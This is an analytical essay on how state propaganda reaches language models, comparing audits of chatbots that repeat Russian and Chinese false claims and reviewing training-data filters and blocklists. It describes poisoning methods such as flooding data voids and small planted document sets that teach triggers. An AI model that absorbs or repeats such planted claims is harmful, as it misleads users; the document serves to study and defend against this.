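DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a small language gap can be misleading. Its Chinese-language answers about China were the more favourable ones in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. To compare models with one another, *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and estimates its chance of beating competitor $j$ as

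$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so it would give the more favourable answer about China in roughly 40 of 41 comparisons with an average model. But a tester who looked only at the difference between languages would have ranked it among the less slanted models.

### Favourable answers and false claims

The judges in these studies decided which answer reflected more positively on a leader or institution, but they didn't check whether either was true. Suppose a chatbot mentions China's economic growth when asked in Chinese and its political prisoners when asked in English. The first answer is more favourable, but both could be accurate. The results therefore can't show what share of the favourable answers contained a false claim, let alone one that an official knew to be false.

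The Llama 2 copy's answer that China is a democracy comes closest. Most political scientists would call it false, but the party uses "democracy" in its own sense, so a fact-checker would first have to settle what the word means. The claim that people can vote by text is much easier to check.

The text also differs from a planted lie in its origin, because Chinese officials wrote it for newspaper readers and users of a study app. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* quotes their description of the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". The researchers expect governments to try in future, if they haven't started already. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they consider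 it unclear whether later AI systems will be more or less sensitive to state media.

The study still matters for disinformation because pretraining handles slanted and false sentences in the same way. If scripted news can make a model more favourable to a government, a false claim repeated across the same articles could presumably enter the model too. To test this, researchers could find claims in the scripted articles that can be shown to be false, then ask models neutral questions about them in Chinese and English. For comparison, they would also need equally plausible false claims that the articles never made, as in a test of voting hoaxes.

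*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put factual questions about Taiwan to 17 models in both languages, because some points, such as the fact that the Chinese Communist Party has never governed the island, can be verified. Fifteen of the models differed in accuracy between the languages, and one scored perfectly in both. A gap in accuracy is more relevant to disinformation than a gap in tone, but it still doesn't identify the text that a model learned from.

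Language could also affect what a model learns about voting by text. Mackey posted his image in Spanish as well as English, but American election offices publish so much in Spanish that a model would also read a lot of true text on the subject. In a language with only a few hundred pages about American elections, a hoaxer could write most of what a model reads about them. A model might still apply the correct rule it learned in English, since some of Llama 2's new slant spread from Chinese to other languages. That transfer was strongest between languages with similar writing systems, so voters who use a rare script would probably benefit least.

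## Tests of deployed chatbots with state-backed false claims

Waight and colleagues judged the tone of chatbots' answers without checking whether the answers were true. Other researchers have asked chatbots about specific false claims that Russia, China or Iran spread, and counted how many answers repeated them. The published rates range from 3% to 71%. Most of these tests let the chatbots search the web, so a false answer may come from search results rather than training data.

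### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. The Daily Declaration (2025) quotes one of the questions, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, but six chatbots said he had. One of them said he had reportedly objected to critical posts about himself, and cited three articles. Overall, the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza (2025).

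Many people cited this figure as evidence that Russia was successfully grooming language models. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all connected to web search, with 13 questions. They asked each chatbot every question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three concerned well-known claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, and five concerned obscure ones, such as the Pentagon supervising 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

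Twenty-one answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also said it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

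A June 2024 NewsGuard audit suggests how much counting answers with disclaimers could change the rate. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the audit's 570 answers stated the false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The rate is 27% without the answers that carried disclaimers and 32% with them. If the 2025 audit had a similar mix, disclaimers would explain only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%.

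The wording of the questions probably explains more. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which assumes he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. Their question tests whether a chatbot treats the claim as true, while NewsGuard's also tests whether it will correct a user who believes the claim.

Timing may matter too, because companies fix answers that reporters flag. After reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) showed Microsoft the searches on which its AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test a month after NewsGuard's report. By then, the companies had had time to react, and news coverage of the report had given search engines new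 pages that called the claims false. Their 5% rate in April therefore doesn't show that NewsGuard's 33% rate was wrong in March.

### Data voids as an explanation

All 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own obscure ones. The three questions about well-known claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have put Pravda links into answers of every kind. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, where they could find little else.

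The prediction behind this argument is doubtful, because grooming would also be expected to produce links that appear only in data voids. Flooding the web should work best on subjects that nobody else has written about, just as 250 documents were enough to teach a model a trigger phrase that no other text contradicted. An invented event also tends to create its own data void, because journalists seldom report that something didn't happen.

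The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does. The Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably be more selective. This is reasonable evidence about the operators' intentions, but indiscriminate copying fills data voids regardless of their aim.

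NewsGuard's side doesn't dispute that data voids matter. Four months before the Harvard study came out, McKenzie Sadeghi, who wrote the audit with Isis Blachez, published *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which described propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. In *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (2026), Sadeghi maintains that the network meant models to absorb its claims. The two sides mostly disagree about the network's intent and how often an ordinary user would run into the problem.

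Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers in the Harvard study. The published percentages imply that Gemini, which never linked to Pravda, gave 14 of the 21 false confirmations. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda links. At least 17 of the 21 false answers didn't rely on a Pravda page that the chatbot cited.

Gemini's false answers also varied between sessions, with two answers to the same question disagreeing 17% of the time. They would have disagreed about 23% of the time ($2 \times 0.135 \times 0.865$) if each answer had independently had a 13.5% chance of confirming the claim, and never if Gemini had got the same questions wrong in every session. The observed rate looks more like guessing on yes-or-no questions than like a claim the model had firmly learned, although changes in its search results could have the same effect.

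### Citing, mentioning and asserting a claim

Some widely reported figures count citations without measuring whether the chatbot agreed with the page it cited. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, examined the sources AI platforms cite when asked about international conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the study's main result, that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of responses.

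The Institute for Strategic Dialogue got a lower figure for Russian outlets alone. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) studied how chatbots cite Russian state media in answers about the war in Ukraine. The test used 300 questions in five languages and four chatbots, and nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Some of these references may be correct sourcing, such as citing RT for a Kremlin announcement.

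Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three of them produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) treats this as a way around the EU's ban on the outlets, and it may well be. But an accurate summary of what RT is reporting isn't a false answer to someone who asked for one, so this test is weaker evidence about whether chatbots believe the outlets' claims.

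The British think tank Demos looked at how chatbots used the material they cited. Its researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which calls itself a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The claims were lurid, for example that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports how the researchers classified answers from five models in English, German and French:

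- In 16.6%, the model endorsed the claim, or repeated it uncritically and treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.
- In 30.9%, it discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions.
- In 52%, it rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

Demos collected about 3,000 answers, so around 500 were in the first group. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat.

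The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which analyses disinformation in online media, reported the highest rate. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and warned the reader about it. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry said so, but that every report it had found came from Russian state media and it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

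GDI also reports that Claude presented 28% of the claims it repeated as true, and Mistral 48%. Multiplying these shares by each model's overall repetition rate gives 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. On this narrower definition, the results of GDI's test, the most alarming of the tests, are in the same range as those of several others.

For their headline figure, NPR and NewsGuard counted successes instead of failures, and they used a stricter rule. They tested six chatbots with web access on 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at some point, and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the answers passed.

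Some of the responses counted as failures contained useful warnings. When the researchers asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunkings. Google objected that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links. That objection is partly fair, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph of Meta AI's answer would have believed the story.

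Refusals can also raise a failure rate. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots refusing to answer. A refusal doesn't repeat the falsehood, so the 53% doesn't measure how often the chatbots repeated false claims.

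*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports the lowest rate of repeated claims. It tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. Of 2,268 answers, 3% repeated the fabrication, 81% rejected it, and 16% left it unclear whether the story was true. Counting every answer that did not reject the fabrication as a failure would give a failure rate of 19%.

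| Test | Claims | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 63 fabrications from eight operations | Repeating the claim | 3% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, from well-known claims to obscure ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim, or repeating it uncritically | 16.6% |
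| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 recent claims | Anything short of a clear debunking | about 25% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| GDI, claims presented as true | Claims in data voids | Asserting the claim as fact | 20% and 34% |
| GDI, as published | Claims in data voids | Stating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

### Subjects, wording and languages

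The results vary with the choice of claims as well as the scoring rules. GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention, so its 70% figure applies to two models' behaviour in these data voids, not to questions about the war in general. In the study of 63 fabrications, models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the rest. The overall rate of 81% implies that such organisations had debunked only about three in ten of the fabrications.

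NPR describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly reports that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A test that draws its claims from a fact-checker's archive will therefore tend to find lower rates of inaccuracy than one that uses claims nobody has rebutted. NewsGuard's tests fall in between, because NewsGuard writes its own fact-checks but the claims are often only weeks old.

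A leading question can also push a chatbot to go along with the user, but it doesn't always work. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All six corrected the premise, and Gemini attributed the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. The attack was major news, so plenty of accurate pages were available.

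The language of the question can change which pages a chatbot finds. In April 2026, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat repeated state-backed falsehoods 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, according to *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026). The difference is modest and might be noise if the sample was small.

The effect of the sources is clearer in answers about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, for which Chinese and Russian outlets had spread inflated signature counts. NewsGuard reports that when researchers asked in Mandarin how many people had signed, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek said over a third of the population had, citing the Mandarin site of Russia's Sputnik. In NPR's English test, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Because these are different chatbots, language may not be the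 only reason their answers differed.

Searching across languages can also help when there is a data void in English. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had still found and summarised the debunking.

The choice of model also matters. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model Demos tested and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw models in the test from its finished assistant. Meta made the same complaint about the voting test in 2024. These objections are a good reason not to treat Demos' 16.6% as the rate for the public versions, although other companies build products on such models.

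None of these rates measures how often ordinary people get a false answer, because the researchers chose the questions. Google called NPR's queries "rare". Alyukov and colleagues argue that few users would ask such narrow questions, and want companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask.

NPR also put the same questions to four search engines, the usual alternative to a chatbot, and counted a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed to challenge a claim less often than the search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared.

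### Claims too new for the training data

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested the chatbots on claims that had first appeared between December 2025 and that month. A model whose training data ended before December could not have learned the claims from it, and a model with a later cutoff was probably trained on very little text about them. When a chatbot repeated such a claim with details, it had almost certainly retrieved them from the web.

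The same is true of Volnoye, the village GDI asked about. Russia's defence ministry announced its capture on 19 July 2026, and Mistral repeated the announcement the following month. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. A stable belief in the weights would not produce that pattern, but it could easily result from searches returning different pages or from random variation in how the model uses them.

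A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a very new site, even if it wasn't trained on the claim and no large network of pages has spread it. In April 2026, Le Chat confirmed a false story that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to turn it into a "doomsday plane". Its sources included EUInfo.net, a fake European news site whose address was registered one day before it published the story, according to NewsGuard.

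*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), the source of the Demos figures, also says that this kind of manipulation affects what models retrieve from the live web and is distinct from attacking their training data. The answers in the Demos test cited the foundation's material through 437 links across sites that repeated one another, so one source looked like many. Of the pages Demos audited, 98% let AI crawlers copy their text without limits. Training crawlers could also collect these pages easily, but the test gives no sign that any model had learned from them.

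OpenAI made a similar distinction in response to the study by Maristany de las Casas. The Odessa Journal reports that a company representative said part of the problem came from search results and not from direct manipulation of the model. OpenAI has an interest in blaming other people's web pages, but the dates support its explanation.

Even NewsGuard's 2025 report, as quoted by Meduza, fits this reading, because it accused the Pravda network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Two of the Pravda articles that Alyukov and colleagues used for their questions dated from February and March 2025, only weeks before their test. Common Crawl began archiving the network heavily in late 2024, so few of its pages can have reached the training data of the models that either team tested.

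Training can still affect how a chatbot uses a page it finds. A model that has learned that Sputnik is a state outlet, or that a similar story was false, may be less likely to repeat the page's claims. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of better sources on those claims may have caused both the failures and the use of state-aligned sources.

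### Tests without web search

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes as government-sponsored, tested how well 60 models resist 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The models had no help from web search or other tools, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*, so their answers came from their weights.

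The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test of 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian, with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 for repeating Russian talking points to 5 for a balanced response, and experts from the Estonian organisation Propastop checked the grading. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own, so the exact order at the top is somewhat uncertain. Mistral's low scores are more convincing because its chatbot, Le Chat, also did badly in a separate test by NewsGuard.

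Desmarais reports that the four Mistral models each scored below 40% and that at least 12 of their answers referred to outlets such as RT or Sputnik. If search was off, those names must have come from training, though the models could still have invented the reports they attributed to the outlets. This is some evidence that Russian state media affected the weights. Desmarais also reports that NewsGuard considers the Pravda network the likely cause of Mistral's problems. That might be true of Le Chat's search results, but the narratives in the Estonian test are much older than most Pravda pages, and a model could have learned them from thousands of other sources.

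A low score can also mean several things, partly because the narratives differ. One holds that Russia legitimately evacuated Ukrainian children from war zones, and another that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastwards. The NATO claim depends partly on what Western officials said in private talks around 1990 and how much weight to give it, so an answer can be slanted without saying anything plainly false. A model that fails only on manipulative questions may be accepting their premise. A model with little post-training on these subjects may repeat claims that its competitors have also learned but no longer state.

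Comparing models that share a base reduces this last problem. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three versions of it that other developers had trained further: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. All four are open-weight models with about 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran them without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and apparently without a search tool.

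The questions covered ten disputed narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each question, the model was given a factual position and the Russian one, and had to divide 100% between them. In one version of the prompt, the model had to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments first, while in the other it had to write only a few sentences on each side. Ten narratives, four models, three languages and two prompt versions gave 240 results.

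One might expect the model trained on Russian to be the most receptive to Russian claims. When the researchers used the historian's prompt in Russian, the results were nearly the reverse:

| Model | Further training aimed at | Average share given to the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | None | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

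Lapa favoured the Russian position on six of the ten narratives. It gave the factual side 30% on whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime, compared with Saiga's 95%. Both models listed much the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right, but Saiga labelled the opposing arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a legitimate view of history. Lapa averaged 18.5 points below the four models' mean in Russian, 12 below in Ukrainian and 9.5 below in English.

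Kamińska and Klynina conjecture that Saiga's training text included a lot of Russian-language writing that argues against these claims, while Lapa's may have been mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian. They also suggest that Lapa, with little Russian of its own, fell back on what Gemma had learned in Russian. But Gemma gave the factual side 70%, so falling back on it wouldn't produce Lapa's 50.5%. Perhaps the further training weakened some of Gemma's post-training, which could let Lapa repeat material that Gemma had learned earlier.

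The percentages can conflict with the model's written answer and change with the prompt. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence for the factual position was much stronger, then gave that position 35%. With the shorter prompt, it gave 75%. The researchers got the same number in all five runs of every prompt, but this was expected because they had turned off random sampling. A percentage the model is required to give also differs from what a user would normally read.

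All four models gave exactly 75% to the factual position on Russia's annexation of Crimea. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the number of legal documents about Crimea in the training data. But two of the models also produced identical text, which a common ancestor model is enough to explain.

The most direct evidence that deployed models learned something about particular state-backed fabrications comes from the corrections they repeat. In exploratory analyses, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* found that models echoed the specific vocabulary of published fact-checks when those fact-checks had appeared early enough to be in their training data. This timing suggests learning, because a chatbot that had looked up a fact-check could echo it regardless of when it was published. However, fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have spread widely, and news coverage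 of those stories may explain part of the gap between 93% and 76%.

Real fact-checks seem to work better than the warnings that Slocum and colleagues added to their fake documents, and a single fact-check may move a model from hedging about a false claim to clearly rejecting it. But if so little text can correct a model, a few pages might also be enough to teach it a lie that no one has debunked.

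### How to separate the two in one chatbot

A tester could ask a chatbot neutral questions about two sets of false claims, with search off and with search on. The first set would be claims that campaigns spread well before the model's training cutoff, such as the old hoax that Americans can vote by text. The second would be claims that first appeared after the cutoff, which might include a fake announcement from last month that a county is trying out voting by text. The two sets should be equally plausible, as in the test with matched voting claims.

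These invented figures show how one might read the results:

| Share of answers affirming the claim | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from before the cutoff | 9% | 8% |
| Claims from after the cutoff | 4% | 19% |

With search off, the model can't have any information about the newer claims, so the 4% measures guessing and a tendency to answer yes. The rate for older claims, also with search off, is 9%. If the two sets are equally plausible, the extra 5 points come from something the model learned. Search adds 15 points for the newer claims, which come from pages the chatbot retrieved. It slightly improves the answers about older claims, presumably because it finds fact-checks.

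None of the tests of state-backed claims described here combines these comparisons. NPR and GDI used recent claims with search on (the bottom right cell), while the Estonian institute tested older narratives with search off (the top left). Subtracting one test's result from another's would be meaningless because the tests used different models, questions and scoring.

Search can be hard to turn off in public chatbots because they often search without being asked, and an answer without links may still rely on a search. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the text of its answers to work out what it had used. Testing through a developer interface with no search tool attached avoids this problem.

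## Filtering known false narratives out of training data

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before they train a model, and they could try to remove disinformation at the same stage. A model can't absorb a falsehood that never enters its training corpus, and cleaning a corpus once helps every model trained on it. But developers designed the usual cleaning steps to remove spam, pornography and gibberish, and fluent propaganda doesn't resemble any of these.

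### What ordinary cleaning removes

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe in detail how they turned 96 Common Crawl releases into FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

1. They dropped every page whose address was on a blocklist of adult sites.
2. They extracted the text and kept pages that a classifier rated at least 65% likely to be English. Together with some basic rules on quality and repetition, this left about 36 trillion tokens.
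3. They removed near-duplicates within each release, which left 20 trillion.
4. They applied more rules about form. For example, a page had to go if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, or if at least two thirds of its lines were shorter than 30 characters.

To choose these steps, they trained over 70 small models on text cleaned in different ways and compared their scores on general benchmarks, such as common-sense questions. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model repeats propaganda, so a step that removed all propaganda from the text would have looked useless unless it also raised the benchmark scores.

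*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, plus a score for suspicious words in the web address. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, starts from the same kind of adult-content list as FineWeb. There is no reason for such a list to include propaganda sites. The 118 million state media articles that Li, Haider and colleagues collected had passed through one of these two pipelines.

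Removing duplicates works on wording. FineWeb's software breaks each page into five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group agree. If $s$ is the number of sequences the pages share, divided by the number that appear in either, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{duplicate}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

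The chance is 98.8% for pages with $s = 0.85$, 77% at 0.75 and 5% at 0.5. The method therefore catches an article that another site reposts under a new headline, but usually misses a rewritten one.

Even when deduplication works, it keeps one page from each group of duplicates, so the claim stays in the corpus and may appear many times. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl releases in FineWeb, but gave up because this deleted as much as 90% of the oldest releases and the remaining text was worse for training than the deleted text. An article that Common Crawl archived in ten releases can therefore appear in FineWeb ten times. Graf and colleagues added a duplicate filter to their test of planted comments, but it made no difference to how many survived, presumably because the pages around the comments differed.

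Some developers then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. For a version called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier to predict the ratings, and kept only pages scoring 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion tokens. The classifier favoured pages about history, culture and politics, which are also the main subjects of propaganda.

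Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether such a classifier prefers reliable news. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter as OpenAI had described it, training it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. Then they used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

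Their analysis of opinion pieces in school newspapers suggests why. Articles about Trump and the election scored about 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A formal article about an election would score well whoever wrote it. Newer classifiers that learn from a language model's ratings may mark down a notorious hoax, but *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that newer "educational" classifiers also give higher scores to an encyclopedic style, regardless of a page's educational content.

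### Lists of disinformation sites

The simplest way to target propaganda is to add known disinformation sites to a blocklist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer that did this for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 34 European languages. The blocklist included outlets under EU sanctions, domains restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. The developer believed it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda this way.

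It also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and severely restricts what people can say about LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on these subjects mostly give the state's view. Blocking a list of sites can't fix this bias, because it comes from what ordinary people don't dare to publish. However, a topic filter may also remove writing by exiled journalists and forum discussions, and the paper acknowledges that the model may miss some social and cultural nuance.

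No one knows whether the filtering changed the model's answers. Training a second model without the filters for comparison would have cost too much, and the developer did not formally test for political bias. The developer warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

A site list is easy to use and inspect, but it misses text that has been copied to other sites, such as the 88% of matches for Chinese state-coordinated media that Waight and colleagues found outside known government and news sites. Blocking the original site before removing duplicates makes this worse, because the copies elsewhere no longer have an original to match, and one of them stays in the data as if it were the original.

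In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness in search results. They collected pages that four search engines returned for queries in nine languages about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist combining four public lists of Russian propaganda sites missed most of the 388, because many were on mainstream sites.

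This result partly reflects what the researchers counted. One narrative they included is that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt the EU. A newspaper columnist could argue this in good faith, and a list of disinformation sites rightly excludes such columns. The 88% figure is stronger evidence against site lists, since those documents closely resembled text that a government had written or selected.

A list of sites to block would be almost useless against the text-voting hoax. The images circulated on Twitter and 4chan, so a developer could exclude them only by blocking two huge sites full of unrelated posts.

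### Matching pages to debunked claims

A filter could screen pages by what they claim rather than where they came from. Fact-checkers keep catalogues of false claims, and the EU's EUvsDisinfo project maintains one for pro-Kremlin stories. Software could turn each catalogued claim and each passage in the corpus into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick out the passages closest to a claim. A language model would classify each of those passages as asserting the claim, denying it or only mentioning it.

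The second step is essential because a fact-check is about as close in meaning to the false claim as the hoax is. It is also the step where the errors occur. Tonneau and colleagues gave language models much the same task, asking whether a page supported a particular narrative, and the smaller models often mistook a page about the subject for one that endorsed the claim. Human coders made the same mistake. When two of them disagreed, a third decided, choosing "does not support" 62% of the time.

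Even an imperfect filter might help with a specific hoax. In the invented search for "vote by text" and similar phrases in Olmo 3's corpus, about 160 of 8,000 matching pages made the false claim and 1,240 described it as false. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the false pages and wrongly removes 5% of the other 7,840, or 392 pages. In the worst case, all 392 are debunkings, which would leave 16 false pages ($F$) and 848 debunkings ($T$). By the rough formula $F/(F+T)$, the chance that a base model affirms the claim would fall from 11% to 2%.

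A catalogue of debunked claims can't include a claim that nobody has noticed, and certified fact-checkers had debunked only about three in ten of the 63 fabrications in the chatbot test. No published study seems to have measured how well filtering with such a catalogue removes false claims from a training corpus.

### Propaganda classifiers and the base rate

A classifier trained on examples of propaganda could, in principle, recognise false claims that no catalogue contains. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.5% and 99.7% for classifiers that separate articles on propaganda sites from regular news. But the test articles came from the same collections as the training articles, so a classifier could have succeeded by learning the style of particular outlets. The paper also warns that some of the propaganda may be machine-written, which would make it easier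 to detect.

On the more varied pages that Tonneau and colleagues collected, classifiers trained to detect propaganda did much worse. Their F1 score, which combines the share of propaganda they caught and the share of flagged pages that were propaganda, was about 0.5 out of 1. The best large language model scored 0.73.

Accuracy figures also hide how rare the target is. Take the 40,000 or so Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, and put them in a single release of 2 billion pages. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly removes just 0.1% of the rest:

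| | In the crawl | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 40,000 | 39,600 | 400 |
| Other pages | 1,999,960,000 | 1,999,960 | 1,997,960,040 |

The filter removes about 2.04 million pages, of which 1.9% are hostile. For even half of the deleted pages to be hostile, the filter could wrongly delete only about 1 in 50,000 innocent pages.

A developer might reasonably accept losing 0.1% of a corpus to leave only 400 hostile pages if the losses were random, but a propaganda classifier's mistakes will fall mostly on pages that resemble propaganda, such as news about the war, histories of Ukraine and fact-checks. If the crawl has 5 million pages about the war and 1.5 million of the mistakes fall on them, the filter deletes 30% of those pages. With less to learn from about the war, the model might be more vulnerable to whatever propaganda got through.

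Real classifiers are also far less accurate than this imaginary one. An F1 of 0.73 could mean that a model catches 73% of supporting pages and that 73% of the pages it flags are supporting. On the pages in *SWARM*, such a model would wrongly flag about 6% of the non-supporting ones. Applied to the whole crawl, that rate gives 120 million pages, which is too high because every page in the test came up in a search about a Kremlin narrative, and a classifier would seldom mistake an unrelated page, such as a recipe, for a supporting one.

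Developers can reduce the errors by checking only pages on the relevant subject. Suppose a word search picks out 5 million pages, including all 40,000 hostile ones. A classifier with the same error rates would remove 29,200 hostile pages and about 298,000 others. The ratio of harmless to hostile pages removed would fall from 50 to about ten, but that is still a large loss from a single subject.

Propaganda is also a poor indicator of false information. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, annotators marked no more than 30% of French articles from propaganda sites as containing false information. A filter that removed every article from these sites would delete a lot of text that is slanted but true.

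### Labelling sources instead of removing them

A developer could keep doubtful pages and mark them, for instance by starting each document with the name of its site or a reliability rating. In training, the model would then predict each token from the label $s$ as well as from the earlier text:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

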